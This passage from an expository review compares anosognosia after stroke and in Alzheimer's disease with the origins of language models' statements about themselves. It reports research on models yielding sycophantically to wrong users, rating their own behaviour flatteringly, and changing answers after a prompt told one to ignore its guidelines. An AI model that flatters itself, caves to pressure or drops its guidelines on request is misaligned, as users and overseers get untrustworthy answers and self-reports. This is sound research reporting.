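Brain scans also offer some support. High forecasts after a failure on the left were associated with damage to the insula, the putamen, parts of the temporal and parietal cortex, and a long nerve tract that connects the region where those two lobes meet to the lower frontal cortex. This tract is part of the ventral attention network, which helps people turn their attention to unexpected things that matter to them. In *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon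 and colleagues (2019) had studied a much larger sample of 174 patients and linked anosognosia to disconnection of the same network, together with the limbic system, which is important for emotion and memory, and a circuit that helps prepare movements.

But damage to the same tract, and to the hippocampus and amygdala, was also associated with high forecasts before the attempt, so the scans don't distinguish patients who fail to revise an estimate from patients who start with a high one. Kirsch and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say they had too few patients for a stricter statistical threshold.

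### Wrong guesses at riddles

If patients give new evidence too little weight, they might also be slow to revise beliefs unrelated to their bodies. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) tested this in *The riddle of anosognosia* by asking people to guess a word from increasingly informative clues. After each clue, participants proposed a word and rated their confidence in it.

Patients with anosognosia were more confident than healthy people and patients without it, even when the clues were too vague to justify any answer. When a new clue contradicted their guess, they often stuck to the guess. General problems with reasoning or memory did not account for this. In the formula's terms, their priors were too precise. Kirsch and colleagues found that their patients with anosognosia seemed less confident than the others when rating an attempt they had just made, which may be part of the same problem.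 Either overly precise priors or low confidence in judging an attempt would reduce the weight of a failure.

Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues (2024), in *Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia*, gave the same riddles to 29 people who had lost half of their field of vision after a stroke. The twelve who were unaware of the loss were more confident than the other patients and healthy people after the first two of the five clues, when many answers were still possible. They did not differ significantly from the other patients in memory, mental flexibility or general cognitive impairment. Klingbeil and colleagues suggest that overconfidence contributes to unawareness of more than one kind of deficit. Their results replicate the earlier work in a different disorder, but they support the finding about confidence more than the one about clinging to wrong guesses.

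Vocat and colleagues also found that every patient had the right answer by the last clue, so the patients could abandon a wrong guess when the evidence was good enough. Why, then, doesn't a motionless arm convince them that they can't move it?

Unlike the last clue, which ruled out every other word, a failed attempt rarely rules out every other explanation. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, describe patients who attribute their trouble to a sprain, a fracture or a recent cold. Often they really have or once had the ailment, and their explanations can become more elaborate as the doctor presses the point. The patient who said they would have managed the gloves at home was similarly blaming the circumstances. People who do this may be quite certain that they failed, but they don't think the failure is evidence of what they can normally do.

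The formula uses a single number for the precision of the evidence, so a low number could mean either that patients are unsure they failed or that they know they failed but don't think it counts. The patients' answers fit the second reading better, because most of them rated their attempts as poor. Kirsch and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, that patients don't treat an error as important beyond the situation in which it happened.

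A general tendency to overconfidence does not easily explain why a patient would accept that the leg is paralysed but deny that the arm is. Vocat and colleagues offer a partial answer. They think the tendency leads to anosognosia only when combined with a loss of movement, position sense or attention. If so, poor revision would protect a false belief only where the evidence against it was already poor or easy to explain away. A paralysed leg is hard to explain away when trying to stand, while a person can get through much of a day in hospital with one good arm. This explanation is a guess, and it would not cover patients who admit that the arm is paralysed but deny that the leg is.

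The conference abstract *Visual and Motor Anosognosia* also points to a mixture of general and specific causes. It compares scans of patients unaware of their blindness with those of patients unaware of their paralysis. It reports that the damage was specific to vision or movement, but that the resulting disconnections converged on the region between the temporal and parietal lobes. The blind patients' scans came from 16 published cases, redrawn on a standard brain.

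### Objections to neglect as the cause

The neurologist Guido Gainotti rejects the idea that anosognosia is a by-product of neglect. In a 2026 review, *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, he points out that patients with both conditions still deny their weakness when an examiner shows them the paralysed limb on their right, where their attention is intact. If inattention fully explained the denial, moving the limb into view should end it.

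*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found nine treatment studies, none with more than eight patients. In one, a patient's neglect improved with prism glasses, which shift the visible world sideways, but the anosognosia did not. In a pilot study of four patients, training improved awareness by having them attempt an action, fail, and then analyse the error. This also fits the idea that patients can notice a failure without drawing a conclusion from it.

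Kirsch and colleagues can accept most of this. They say that neglect is neither necessary nor sufficient for anosognosia, and their patients started out with unrealistic forecasts on both sides. They claim only that neglect makes it harder to learn from a failure. A study that followed 58 patients for six months after a stroke gives this some support. According to the summary in Caronna's *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2011), loss of position sense was most closely tied to anosognosia in the first days, and neglect and disorientation mattered more a week later. Neglect may therefore help explain why some patients stay unaware more than why patients are unaware at first. But disorientation followed the same pattern, so attention to the left can't be the only factor.

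Gainotti favours the suggestion that these strokes damage a system for regulating emotion, so that patients deny the paralysis because they can't tolerate the distress of knowing about it. He cites a man who became aware of his paralysis after watching videos of himself, found this extremely distressing, and later tried to avoid further sessions. An emotional explanation would account rather well for patients who notice a failure but keep the old belief, since it is easier to admit to one bad attempt with a pair of gloves than to admit that one may never dress without help again. It doesn't explain why the side of the table matters. Caronna also reports that the six-month study found no association between anosognosia and personality or emotional traits.

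Another possibility is that two separate faults preserve the old belief. The chapter *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* (2024) describes anosognosia as a "continued-belief delusion", an old belief that the patient fails to give up. In this account, damage to the control of movement deprives patients of the immediate experience of failing to move. They could still infer from everyday mishaps that they are paralysed, but a second impairment, perhaps of memory, error detection or planning, prevents them from using that evidence to reject the belief. Kirsch and colleagues instead think that attention, monitoring and belief revision normally work together, and that the stroke disconnects them.

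The difference between the left and right sides of the table could help to decide between these views. A general impairment in evaluating beliefs should disrupt learning from failures on both sides. If a larger study confirmed that patients learn from failures on the right but not on the left, that would support Kirsch and colleagues' view. If the study found no difference, the case for giving attention a special role would be much weaker.

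A simpler possibility is that patients forget. Langer and Bogousslavsky retell the case of a woman who, after a doctor had repeatedly confronted her with her paralysis, conceded, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When the doctor asked very soon afterwards whether she believed it, she said no. *The adamant adherence to a prior belief*, a paper mainly about anorexia, raises the possibility that such insights never pass from working memory, which holds information for a few moments, into long-term memory. Forgetting can't easily explain the rebound in Kirsch and colleagues' experiment, where patients made the new forecast immediately after rating the attempt, but it could explain why a patient who accepts the paralysis one day has to discover it again the next.

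## Outdated self-knowledge caused by memory loss

Forgetting is a more obvious possible cause in Alzheimer's disease, a progressive dementia that usually affects memory early. Many people with the disease do not acknowledge that their memory is failing, and neurologists also call this anosognosia. Ansell (2003), in *Anosognosia in Older People with Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease*, cites estimates of how common this is, from 20 to 80 per cent. It can be dangerous. In 1993, Hunt and colleagues found that people with mild dementia who had failed a driving assessment had little awareness of how badly they had driven.

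Someone who keeps missing appointments has plenty of evidence that their memory is bad, but they can only use that evidence if they remember it. They could notice each lapse as it happened, forget it, and still describe their memory as it was ten years ago.

### Agnew and Morris's model

In 1998, S. K. Agnew and Robin Morris proposed a model of how people keep track of how good their memory is. As Ansell describes it, the following happens when someone forgets a neighbour's name:

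1. The lapse enters episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. From there, information about it goes to a conscious awareness system, and the person notices the lapse.
2. The same information goes to a comparator, which checks it against a store of personal knowledge. This store is part of semantic memory, or memory for facts, and contains facts about oneself such as "I am good with names".
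3. If the lapse and the stored fact disagree, the person becomes aware of the discrepancy.
4. The comparator also revises the store, so that the person expects to have trouble with names in future.

This comparator checks a performance against a stored fact about oneself, unlike the comparator in theories of movement, which checks a sensation against a prediction.

The model has three types of unawareness, depending on where the damage is:

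- Mnemonic anosognosia comes from damage to the link between the comparator and the store. People notice the lapse but can't revise the store, and so they forget that they forget. They may still become anxious about introductions, because some learning happens without awareness.
- Executive anosognosia comes from damage to the comparator. People may know that they forgot the name, but not that this is any worse than they used to be.
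- Primary anosognosia comes from damage to the conscious awareness system. It makes people unaware of failings of every kind, not just of memory.

Either memory loss or a broken comparator can leave a person's stored self-knowledge out of date, so an outdated self-description doesn't by itself show that memory is the cause. The mnemonic and executive types differ in what people say immediately after a lapse.

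### The petrified self

Mograbi, Brown and Morris (2009), in *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, proposed that a failure to update personal information partly explains unawareness in Alzheimer's disease. They called the result the "petrified self". In their account, damage to the hippocampus and other structures that form lasting memories prevents the brain from storing new facts about oneself, while a core of older self-knowledge survives because the brain consolidated it long ago.

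*The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the evidence for the hypothesis, which Morris and Mograbi had helped propose. Most of the studies it cites found that people with Alzheimer's disease remember their distant past better than recent years. Facts about their lives, such as where they worked, also tend to last longer than memories of particular events. A few studies found no difference between periods of life. Lenzoni and colleagues think this may be due to an interview method that spreads a small number of memories over many periods. But even if the old knowledge survives, patients might not be using it when they judge their memory.

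More direct evidence comes from asking patients to judge their memory several times. In *Anosognosia for memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease*, Stewart, McGeown and colleagues (2010) gave a word-pair memory test to 23 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy older people. Participants estimated their performance before the test, immediately after it and an hour later. The patients were generally less accurate than the healthy participants and tended to overestimate their memory. According to Lenzoni and colleagues, the patients' estimates were more accurate just after the test, but an hour later they were as poor as before it. Agnew and Morris's model predicts this pattern for mnemonic anosognosia.

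Ansell had tested the model earlier, with less clear results. Eighteen people with early Alzheimer's disease and 18 healthy older people read three lists of ten words. They predicted how many words they would recall before and after reading each list, and then tried to recall them. They also answered six yes-or-no questions about their everyday memory before the first list, after the last one and after a 20-minute break.

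Before the first list, the patients overestimated how many words they would recall, while the healthy people underestimated it. By the third list, the patients' predictions were significantly more accurate (p = 0.03), and after it they admitted to more everyday memory problems than before (p = 0.02). After the break, their predictions for another list did not differ significantly from those before the third list (p = 0.10). Ansell concluded that they had kept most of their new awareness.

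But the prediction after the break was not clearly different from the first one either (p = 0.05). The patients' answers about everyday memory after the break also didn't differ significantly from their answers before the lists or just after them. With 18 patients, the study can't really show whether they kept the new awareness or were losing it. Answers did revert on one question, "Is your memory as good as ever?" Just after the lists, the patients were as likely to acknowledge a problem as the people who knew them. After the break, the proportion of patients who acknowledged one was back where it had started.

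Ansell suggests that a longer break would have returned the patients to their original level of awareness, and Stewart and colleagues' result after an hour fits this. But the two studies used different patients and different tests, so the extra 40 minutes may not explain the difference. Ansell's patients also spent the break with the person who had just tested their memory, which may have helped remind them.

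Ansell also compared initially unaware patients who improved with those who did not. The patients who improved had less difficulty on average with a clock-drawing test of planning and self-monitoring. One would expect this difference if only the patients who improved had a working comparator, but the groups were too small for a statistical test.

### Objections to a purely memory-based explanation

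Lenzoni and colleagues accept that memory loss is not the only cause of unawareness. In some studies, patients could predict their overall score but were poor at judging whether individual answers were right. This suggests that they had trouble monitoring their performance as well as storing the result. Brain scans also mostly link unawareness to the frontal lobes and the neighbouring cingulate cortex, which fits a damaged comparator better than a damaged store. Other scans show weaker connections between frontal areas and the hippocampus, which could disrupt either the comparison or the update.

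Some of the evidence for the petrified self is also ambiguous. As evidence that patients fail to integrate new information, the review cites two studies in which feedback about performance made little difference to their judgements. But patients who never noticed the discrepancy between the feedback and their judgements, or who noticed it and gave it no weight, would have responded the same way.

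The metaphor can also be misleading. In a study by El Haj and colleagues, people with mild Alzheimer's disease could still use memories to tell a coherent life story, and they were more concerned than healthy people about changes in themselves over time. Lenzoni and colleagues say that it is a misreading of the hypothesis to think the self stops changing completely, at least in the milder stages of the disease.

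Pure amnesia is a more serious problem for this explanation. Ansell notes that people with severe memory loss but few other impairments generally know that their memory is poor. If forgetting one's lapses were enough to cause unawareness, these people should be among the least aware. Alzheimer's disease must therefore impair something besides the memory of individual lapses.

### The case of K.R.

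*Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) describes K.R., a 76-year-old woman who had been a high school guidance counsellor for 35 years. She had severe dementia and scored 9 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test. She could not name a pencil or draw a clock face, and she forgot events within moments. She sometimes believed that her late husband was alive, and her guesses about how long she had lived in her care home ranged from two months to 14 years.

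The researchers asked her twice, two weeks apart, whether each personality trait on a list described her ("Stubborn? Yes or No"). Her two sets of answers correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. A stored belief should produce consistent answers like these, whereas some of the stroke patients changed their minds from one day to the next about whether they had moved.

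Her family said her personality had changed dramatically during the illness, although she seemed unaware of it. The researchers therefore asked her daughter and her caregiver to rate her as she was now, and her daughter and son-in-law to rate her as she had been before the illness. They then compared these ratings with her own.

| Who rated K.R. | Which K.R. they rated | Correlation with her own ratings |
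|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Present | 0.31 |
| Caregiver | Present | −0.11 |
| Daughter | Before the illness | 0.59 |
| Son-in-law | Before the illness | 0.79 |

Only the two correlations with K.R.'s earlier self were statistically significant, so she seems to have been describing, fairly accurately, the person she used to be.

K.R. was similarly accurate about her daughter, whom she had known for decades. Her ratings of her daughter correlated at 0.65 with the daughter's ratings of herself. But she had known her caregiver for only two and a half years, and her ratings of him correlated at just 0.18 with his ratings of himself. Her ratings of him were also inconsistent over two weeks (0.34). Two healthy women of about her age, who lived in the same home and had known him for about as long, rated him much as he rated himself (0.73 and 0.68), so old age alone doesn't explain why K.R. had not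 learned what he was like.

K.R.'s case provides evidence that the studies of paralysis lack, because the researchers could compare what she said with an estimate of what had once been true. The estimate may be inaccurate, since her relatives rated her earlier personality from memory, after years of watching it change, and may have remembered her too fondly. If K.R. also flattered herself, the two sets of ratings would agree even if both were wrong. But if she generally chose flattering answers, her ratings of the caregiver should have been consistent too, and they were not.

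The daughter was also the only person who rated both the present and the earlier K.R. Judging by the reported significance levels, the list had only about two dozen traits, so the difference between her two correlations (0.31 and 0.59) could be due to chance. The son-in-law's ratings strengthen the case, but the researchers don't report any ratings from him of the present K.R. Outdated self-knowledge is still the best explanation of the results as a whole. K.R.'s pattern may also be fairly common, since Ruby, Collette and D'Argembeau (2009), in *Perspective taking to assess self-personality*, note that caregivers of people with Alzheimer's disease often describe personality changes that the patients report less often.

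### Amnesic patients who updated their self-knowledge

K.R. could not remember recent events, but this alone does not seem to explain why her self-knowledge was out of date. Klein and colleagues contrast her with patients who had equally poor memory for events but better self-knowledge. D.B. had no retrievable memories of events in his life but still knew his own personality. K.C., whom the psychologist Endel Tulving described in 1993, had also lost his memory for events, yet could update his knowledge of his personality.

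People can apparently revise their view of themselves without being able to recall the events that changed it. For example, each frustrating afternoon might slightly strengthen the belief "I am impatient", and the belief could remain after the afternoon is forgotten. A similar process might explain why people with pure amnesia know that their memory is bad. If so, K.R. had lost this gradual learning as well as her memory for events, and the petrified self occurs only when both are lost.

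The evidence from K.C. is disputed, however. Lenzoni and colleagues cite a later account of the same patient as an example of amnesia making the self-concept hard to update. He may have been able to revise some kinds of self-knowledge but not others.

Klein and colleagues also conclude that the mind has a separate store for facts about personality. K.R. had lost the names of everyday objects but knew her former traits. R.J., a man with autism, described his own personality reliably and accurately, but his answers to questions like "Is a lemon sour?" did not correlate with those of other people of the same mental age. The researchers suggest that such a store would be useful because people constantly need to predict how they and others will behave.

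K.R. is weaker evidence than R.J. that knowledge of one's own traits is stored separately. She answered yes-or-no questions about her traits but had to name objects and draw a clock unaided, which is harder. R.J. answered yes-or-no questions about both traits and objects. Klein and colleagues also knew of no patient with the opposite pattern, who had lost knowledge of their own traits but kept other components of the self. We would expect this if trait knowledge were just unusually durable, perhaps because people use it so often. Even if a separate store exists, K.R. was unable to update more than her knowledge of herself, since she didn't learn her caregiver's traits either.

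### Underweighted evidence and lost evidence

Memory loss can keep a person's self-estimate out of date even when each failure carries a lot of weight. The man who can't put on his gloves gave his first failure a weight of only one fifth, and each later one a little less, but ten failures still brought his estimate down from 8 out of 10 to 3 because he kept each new estimate. Suppose instead that he gives a failure a weight of four fifths but can't store the result. His estimate falls to 2.4 straight away but is back at 8 by the evening. After ten failures he still starts the next morning at 8, much as a language model with fixed parameters starts each conversation unchanged by the last.

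How soon patients return to their old answer can therefore help to distinguish the two. Kirsch and colleagues' stroke patients raised their estimates again immediately after rating a failed attempt, which left them little time to forget it. Stewart and colleagues' patients improved their estimates after the test but lost the improvement within an hour. The stroke patients who became more aware of their paralysis after criticism, and were unaware again one to three days later, are harder to classify. They might have forgotten what they had realised, or they might have stopped feeling discouraged.

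Forgetting a failure and discounting it are easy to confuse in practice. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026), a review that uses Agnew and Morris's model, describes mnemonic anosognosia as noticing in the moment that something is wrong without updating one's general view of oneself. Kirsch and colleagues' patients also fit that description, although most had admitted the failure only moments before. To tell which problem a patient has, an examiner should also ask whether they remember the attempt. A patient who remembers failing with the gloves but says they would manage at home is discounting the evidence, while one who doesn't remember trying them on has forgotten it.

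## Where a language model's statements about itself come from

K.R. kept describing herself as she had been before her illness, so her self-description was outdated but came from her own life. A language model has no earlier life to describe, so unless it can observe its own workings, whatever it says about itself must come from text in its training or input.

### Pretraining text about people and chatbots

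A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. Given a question, it may continue with another question. People wrote most of the text it learned from, so when it writes "I", the word usually refers to a person.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced models' statements about their own minds back through training. The study used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers had published the training text along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pythia learned from the Pile, a collection of text that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. OLMo 2 learned from later text that includes some of these transcripts, and Šekrst counted phrases in Dolma, a similar collection. Šekrst tested 66 checkpoints from pretraining and three later versions of OLMo 2, generating about 90,000 continuations of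 test prompts.

When asked questions such as "Are you conscious?", Pythia did not answer as an AI. Of 42,500 continuations from its smaller version, 62 contained words claiming that the speaker was an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The typical speaker was an invented person, such as someone talking about meditation.

The OLMo 2 base model's continuations showed more knowledge of chatbots, and 29 per cent mentioned an AI in the third person. But the model seldom wrote as a chatbot outside stories about one. Of the 765 continuations in which the speaker claimed to be an AI, 74 per cent followed a prompt that began a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was just a question, the speaker claimed to be an AI in 0.8 per cent of continuations.

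Šekrst also gave the models the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured how they divided probability among six possible next words. By the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave "access" 96 per cent and "feelings" 0.1 per cent. Pythia gave "access" 94 per cent, although the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pythia must have learned this completion from what people say about themselves. In the Pile, "I don't have access" is about 30 times as common as "I don't have feelings".

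An assistant's claim to lack access to something could therefore come partly from people's remarks about locked files and paywalls. Such an error would not be staleness, because it would not depend on any change in AI systems.

### Chosen dialogues and preferred answers

OLMo 2's developers first trained the base model on chosen dialogues. They then trained it on pairs of answers to the same request to favour the better one, and finally rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Šekrst counted the same phrases in the dialogues and answer pairs as in the two pretraining collections. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

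| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Chosen dialogues | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The chatbot transcripts in OLMo 2's pretraining text didn't teach it the standard denials, though Šekrst had expected them to. The base model's completions stayed much the same over nearly all of its four trillion tokens of pretraining. Training on the chosen dialogues, only about 0.65 billion tokens, changed them at once. The share of continuations in which the speaker claimed to be an AI rose from 1.8 to 31.1 per cent, and the probability of "feelings" in the completion test rose from 0.1 to 25 per cent.

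"I don't have access" comes closest to a statement about tools. It is seven times as frequent in the chosen dialogues as in Dolma, and 15 times as frequent in the answer pairs as in Dolma. But the counts don't show what the speaker lacked access to, or whether the speaker was the assistant. The answer pairs include rejected answers, so the developers may have been training the model to avoid some of these sentences.

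Training on the answer pairs reduced how often OLMo 2 said it had an inner life when asked directly, from 25 to 12 per cent. Šekrst points out that the people who compare answers see only the text, not the model's internal states, so their choices can't make its reports about those states more accurate. Similarly, someone who reads "I can't browse the web" in a pair of answers can't tell whether it will be true of the product the model later runs in.

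Post-training can also make a self-description stale. If developers reuse dialogues they wrote for an assistant without a search tool, they will train the next assistant to deny having one even when it does, no matter how recent its pretraining text is.

Šekrst's results may not carry over to the assistants people use today. The models had 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading assistant, and only OLMo 2 went through post-training. Most of the test questions were about consciousness. Of the ten asked most often, only the one about memory of earlier conversations concerned something an operator can add. Newer pretraining collections probably contain much more chatbot text than Dolma, and may have a larger effect.

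### The chat format, the system prompt and the conversation

When someone types a message to an assistant, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show whose turn it is to speak and that users don't normally see. Šekrst removed the template and gave the post-trained OLMo 2 the same prompts as plain text. The share of continuations in which the speaker claimed to be an AI fell from 34 to 5 per cent. Without the template, the model said it had an inner life in 32 per cent of its answers to direct questions, compared with 8 per cent with the template and 30 per cent before post-training.

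Plain text is an unfamiliar input for a model trained on chats, which may account for some of the change. But the result suggests that OLMo 2 learned in post-training to write the assistant's part when the chat template is present, rather than learning a description that it applies to itself in every context.

The system prompt can supply facts that training left out, such as the model's name. *The Identity Crisis* (Liang, 2025) notes that developers usually settle on the final name after training, so the model can't have learned it. Anthropic's published system prompts begin, "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, began adding a default message with the model's name after users complained that models were misidentifying themselves. Liang's post appears on the blog of a company that sells evaluation software and relies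 partly on screenshots of online chats, but its explanation fits how these products work.

A model's statements about itself also depend on the user's prompt. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 answers were no. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes. When the prompt asked for a diary entry written as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. Unlike K.R., whose answers about her personality were steady, OLMo 2 shows no sign of a stored belief about whether it is conscious.

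### Models that give another company's name

Anyone with access to the developer's records can check a model's answer about its name, which nobody can do for its answer about consciousness. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 recent models ten times each what they were. Only 20 of the 250 replies, or 8 per cent, named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a Chinese company, said all ten times that it was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

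This test was strict, because a model could name the right company and still fail by giving the wrong version. Models do much better when they only have to name their model family. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the correct family in 314 of 320 trials, although none gave its own exact name.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to make models misidentify themselves by hiding questions about their name, company and country in puzzles, stories and images. They followed evasive answers with up to three more questions, and a second language model judged the results. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model claimed a wrong identity in the first person ranged from 0 to 82 per cent. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast were close to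 zero. These figures measure how often models misidentify themselves under pressure, and ordinary users would presumably see such errors less often.

The rates also changed quickly between versions. Kimi's fell from 61 per cent in version K2.5 to 11 per cent in K2.6, and Qwen's from 74 to 14 per cent. Krishna and Jain suggest, but did not test, that the developers had strengthened the models' training about their own identity.

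There are two main explanations for why a model says another company developed it. One is that web text contains so much about ChatGPT that other models learn to answer as ChatGPT would. The Chinese company iFlytek gave this explanation when its model Spark appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. The other is that developers trained the model on another model's outputs, a common and inexpensive method called distillation, and it learned the other company's name from them.

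Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested whether models that misidentify themselves are copies of other models. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping at the first confused answer, and found confusion in seven. They then compared how often these seven used different parts of speech. The patterns differed, so they concluded that the models were distinct and the wrong names were hallucinations, or confident inventions.

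That comparison is evidence against one model being another under a new name, but it can't rule out distillation. A developer could train a model on a modest number of ChatGPT's answers, and the model could learn to call itself ChatGPT without using nouns and verbs in the same proportions. Calling the mistake a "hallucination" also doesn't explain why models so often give the name of a famous competitor.

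Krishna and Jain favour distillation, but they did not know what text the developers had used. Another hint comes from *Know Thyself?* (2025), which asked models to identify the system that had written a passage. Most tended to answer GPT or Claude, and in their written reasoning they associated high-quality text with a few leading model families. The paper suggests that GPT's training data may have included other models' outputs, labelled by source. But a model could also learn which systems are prominent from ordinary web pages.

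The two explanations also overlap, because people post chatbots' answers online and later models learn from them. To separate the explanations, a developer would need to train two otherwise identical models, one without any text from other systems. The language of the question may also matter. Li and colleagues cite an exchange in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. This is easier to explain if the model was drawing on Chinese text about chatbots than if it had a fixed false belief about its identity.

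DeepSeek-V4-Flash's statement "I am GPT-4o mini" isn't stale, because it would still be true if GPT-4o mini said it. But the mistake shows that a self-description can pass from one system to another, which has to happen for text about earlier assistants to mislead later ones. GPT-4's early tendency to call itself GPT-3, which Liang also mentions, is closer to a stale self-model because GPT-3 was its predecessor.

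### Whether a self-report is about the model that gives it

A self-description learned from other systems may still be accurate if the systems are similar. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know anything about their own behaviour beyond what is true of AI assistants in general. They used nine behavioural evaluations, including lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and discriminating between applicants. They tested six smaller models once each and three leading models both with and without reasoning, which gave twelve model entries.

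One of the evaluations measured sycophancy, in this case giving in to a user who is wrong. It worked like this:

1. The researchers gave a model exam questions in many subjects. Whenever it answered correctly, a simulated user insisted on a different answer. The researchers recorded how often the model gave up its correct answer in each subject.
2. They asked the model to predict this rate for each subject.
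3. They asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you".
4. They calculated how well each set of predictions correlated with the measured rates.

If models have special knowledge of themselves, their predictions about "you" should be more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general, but averaged over all the evaluations, they were not. When models had only a description of the situation, the correlation with their actual behaviour was just 0.04 for predictions about themselves and 0.16 for predictions about AI agents in general. When they could read the exact test items, the correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.28, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

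Blandfort and Pawar also found that the predictions a model made about itself after reading the items correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The average of the other models' self-predictions correlated better with a given model's behaviour (0.35) than that model's own self-predictions did. A separate model given a record of the target model's past behaviour also predicted the target better than the target predicted itself with the same record (0.28 against 0.19).

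These correlations would be low even for a well-informed model if the measurements were unreliable. Suppose a model would give up 30 per cent of its correct answers about chemistry. In a test of 20 questions it might give up 20 or 40 per cent, so a perfect forecast of 30 per cent would look wrong. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect forecaster would achieve given this random variation. They simulated repeated measurements, checked how well pairs agreed, and discarded cases where the agreement was too poor. Even when models could see the exact items, the typical self-prediction reached only 27 per cent of its ceiling.

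A null result also means little if a model behaves much like other models, because there is then little specific to that model for it to know. In the evaluation of exam accuracy, models largely did worse on the same subjects, and only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to each model. The figure was about 97 per cent in one set of airline customer service tasks, but that evaluation had only seven test cases for each model, and the models had to make predictions from the opening of a long interaction. The evaluation of discrimination may be the fairest test, because it had 33 cases, much of the variation was specific to each model, and the models had all the relevant information. In that evaluation, the models' predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.26 both when they were asked about "you" and when they were asked about AI agents in general.

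Blandfort and Pawar found some sign of specific knowledge. After they statistically removed what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, item-informed self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the test items in ways that the other models' average behaviour did not capture, which would require no self-knowledge.

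The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that the answers became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. If the bias is real, it could hide staleness, because old descriptions of weaker assistants should lead a model to underrate its skills, while a flattering bias would lead it to overrate them.

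Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, correlations for the leading models' self-reports were only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models' (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is possible. But where the leading models did do better, they were also better at predicting other models, which suggests that they had learned more about AI assistants in general.

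Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' self-reports are mostly generic descriptions, which the models probably learned from text about AI assistants. But a generic description isn't necessarily outdated. The study did not test whether these descriptions fit earlier assistants better than current ones, so it does not show that they are outdated. Most of the evaluations were also about models' tendencies, and a model might know more about its abilities.

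### Evidence for privileged self-knowledge

Some experiments suggest that models have information about themselves that others lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour, and the researchers took this as evidence of privileged access.

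Blandfort and Pawar question the comparison, because a second model that has seen only a limited number of examples may not have learned enough. They prefer to compare a model's predictions with the measured behaviour of many other models. The two studies also asked models to predict different things, so their results could both be right. Binder and colleagues' models had to predict something about a single answer, which a model might do by beginning to compute that answer. A rate such as "how often I give in to pressure" doesn't appear in any one computation, so a model can't work it out this way. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the gains were narrow.

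Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, looked for a link between a model's internal states and its reports. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey inserted the pattern of activations for a known concept and checked whether the model reported that concept. According to Šekrst's summary, Anthropic's Opus models reported it about 20 per cent of the time under favourable conditions, and almost never reported a concept when none had been inserted.

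Generic text about AI assistants can't explain this result, since the model couldn't have learned in training which concept Lindsey would insert. The result is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than an accurate description of the model's habits. But the ability is unreliable, and it concerns what the model is processing at that moment. Lindsey found that the ability was stronger in more capable models, whereas Blandfort and Pawar found no such trend for predictions of behaviour. This again suggests that the two tests measure different things.

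Other experiments that change a model's activations are harder to interpret. Junsol Kim and colleagues (2026) made models more likely to claim consciousness by adding a pattern derived from the difference between responses affirming consciousness and responses denying it. Šekrst objects that a pattern derived from the reports is bound to affect the reports, whether or not they reflect anything else in the model. A convincing experiment has to identify the internal state independently of the reports. Šekrst thinks Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* by exchanging one concept for another inside the model.

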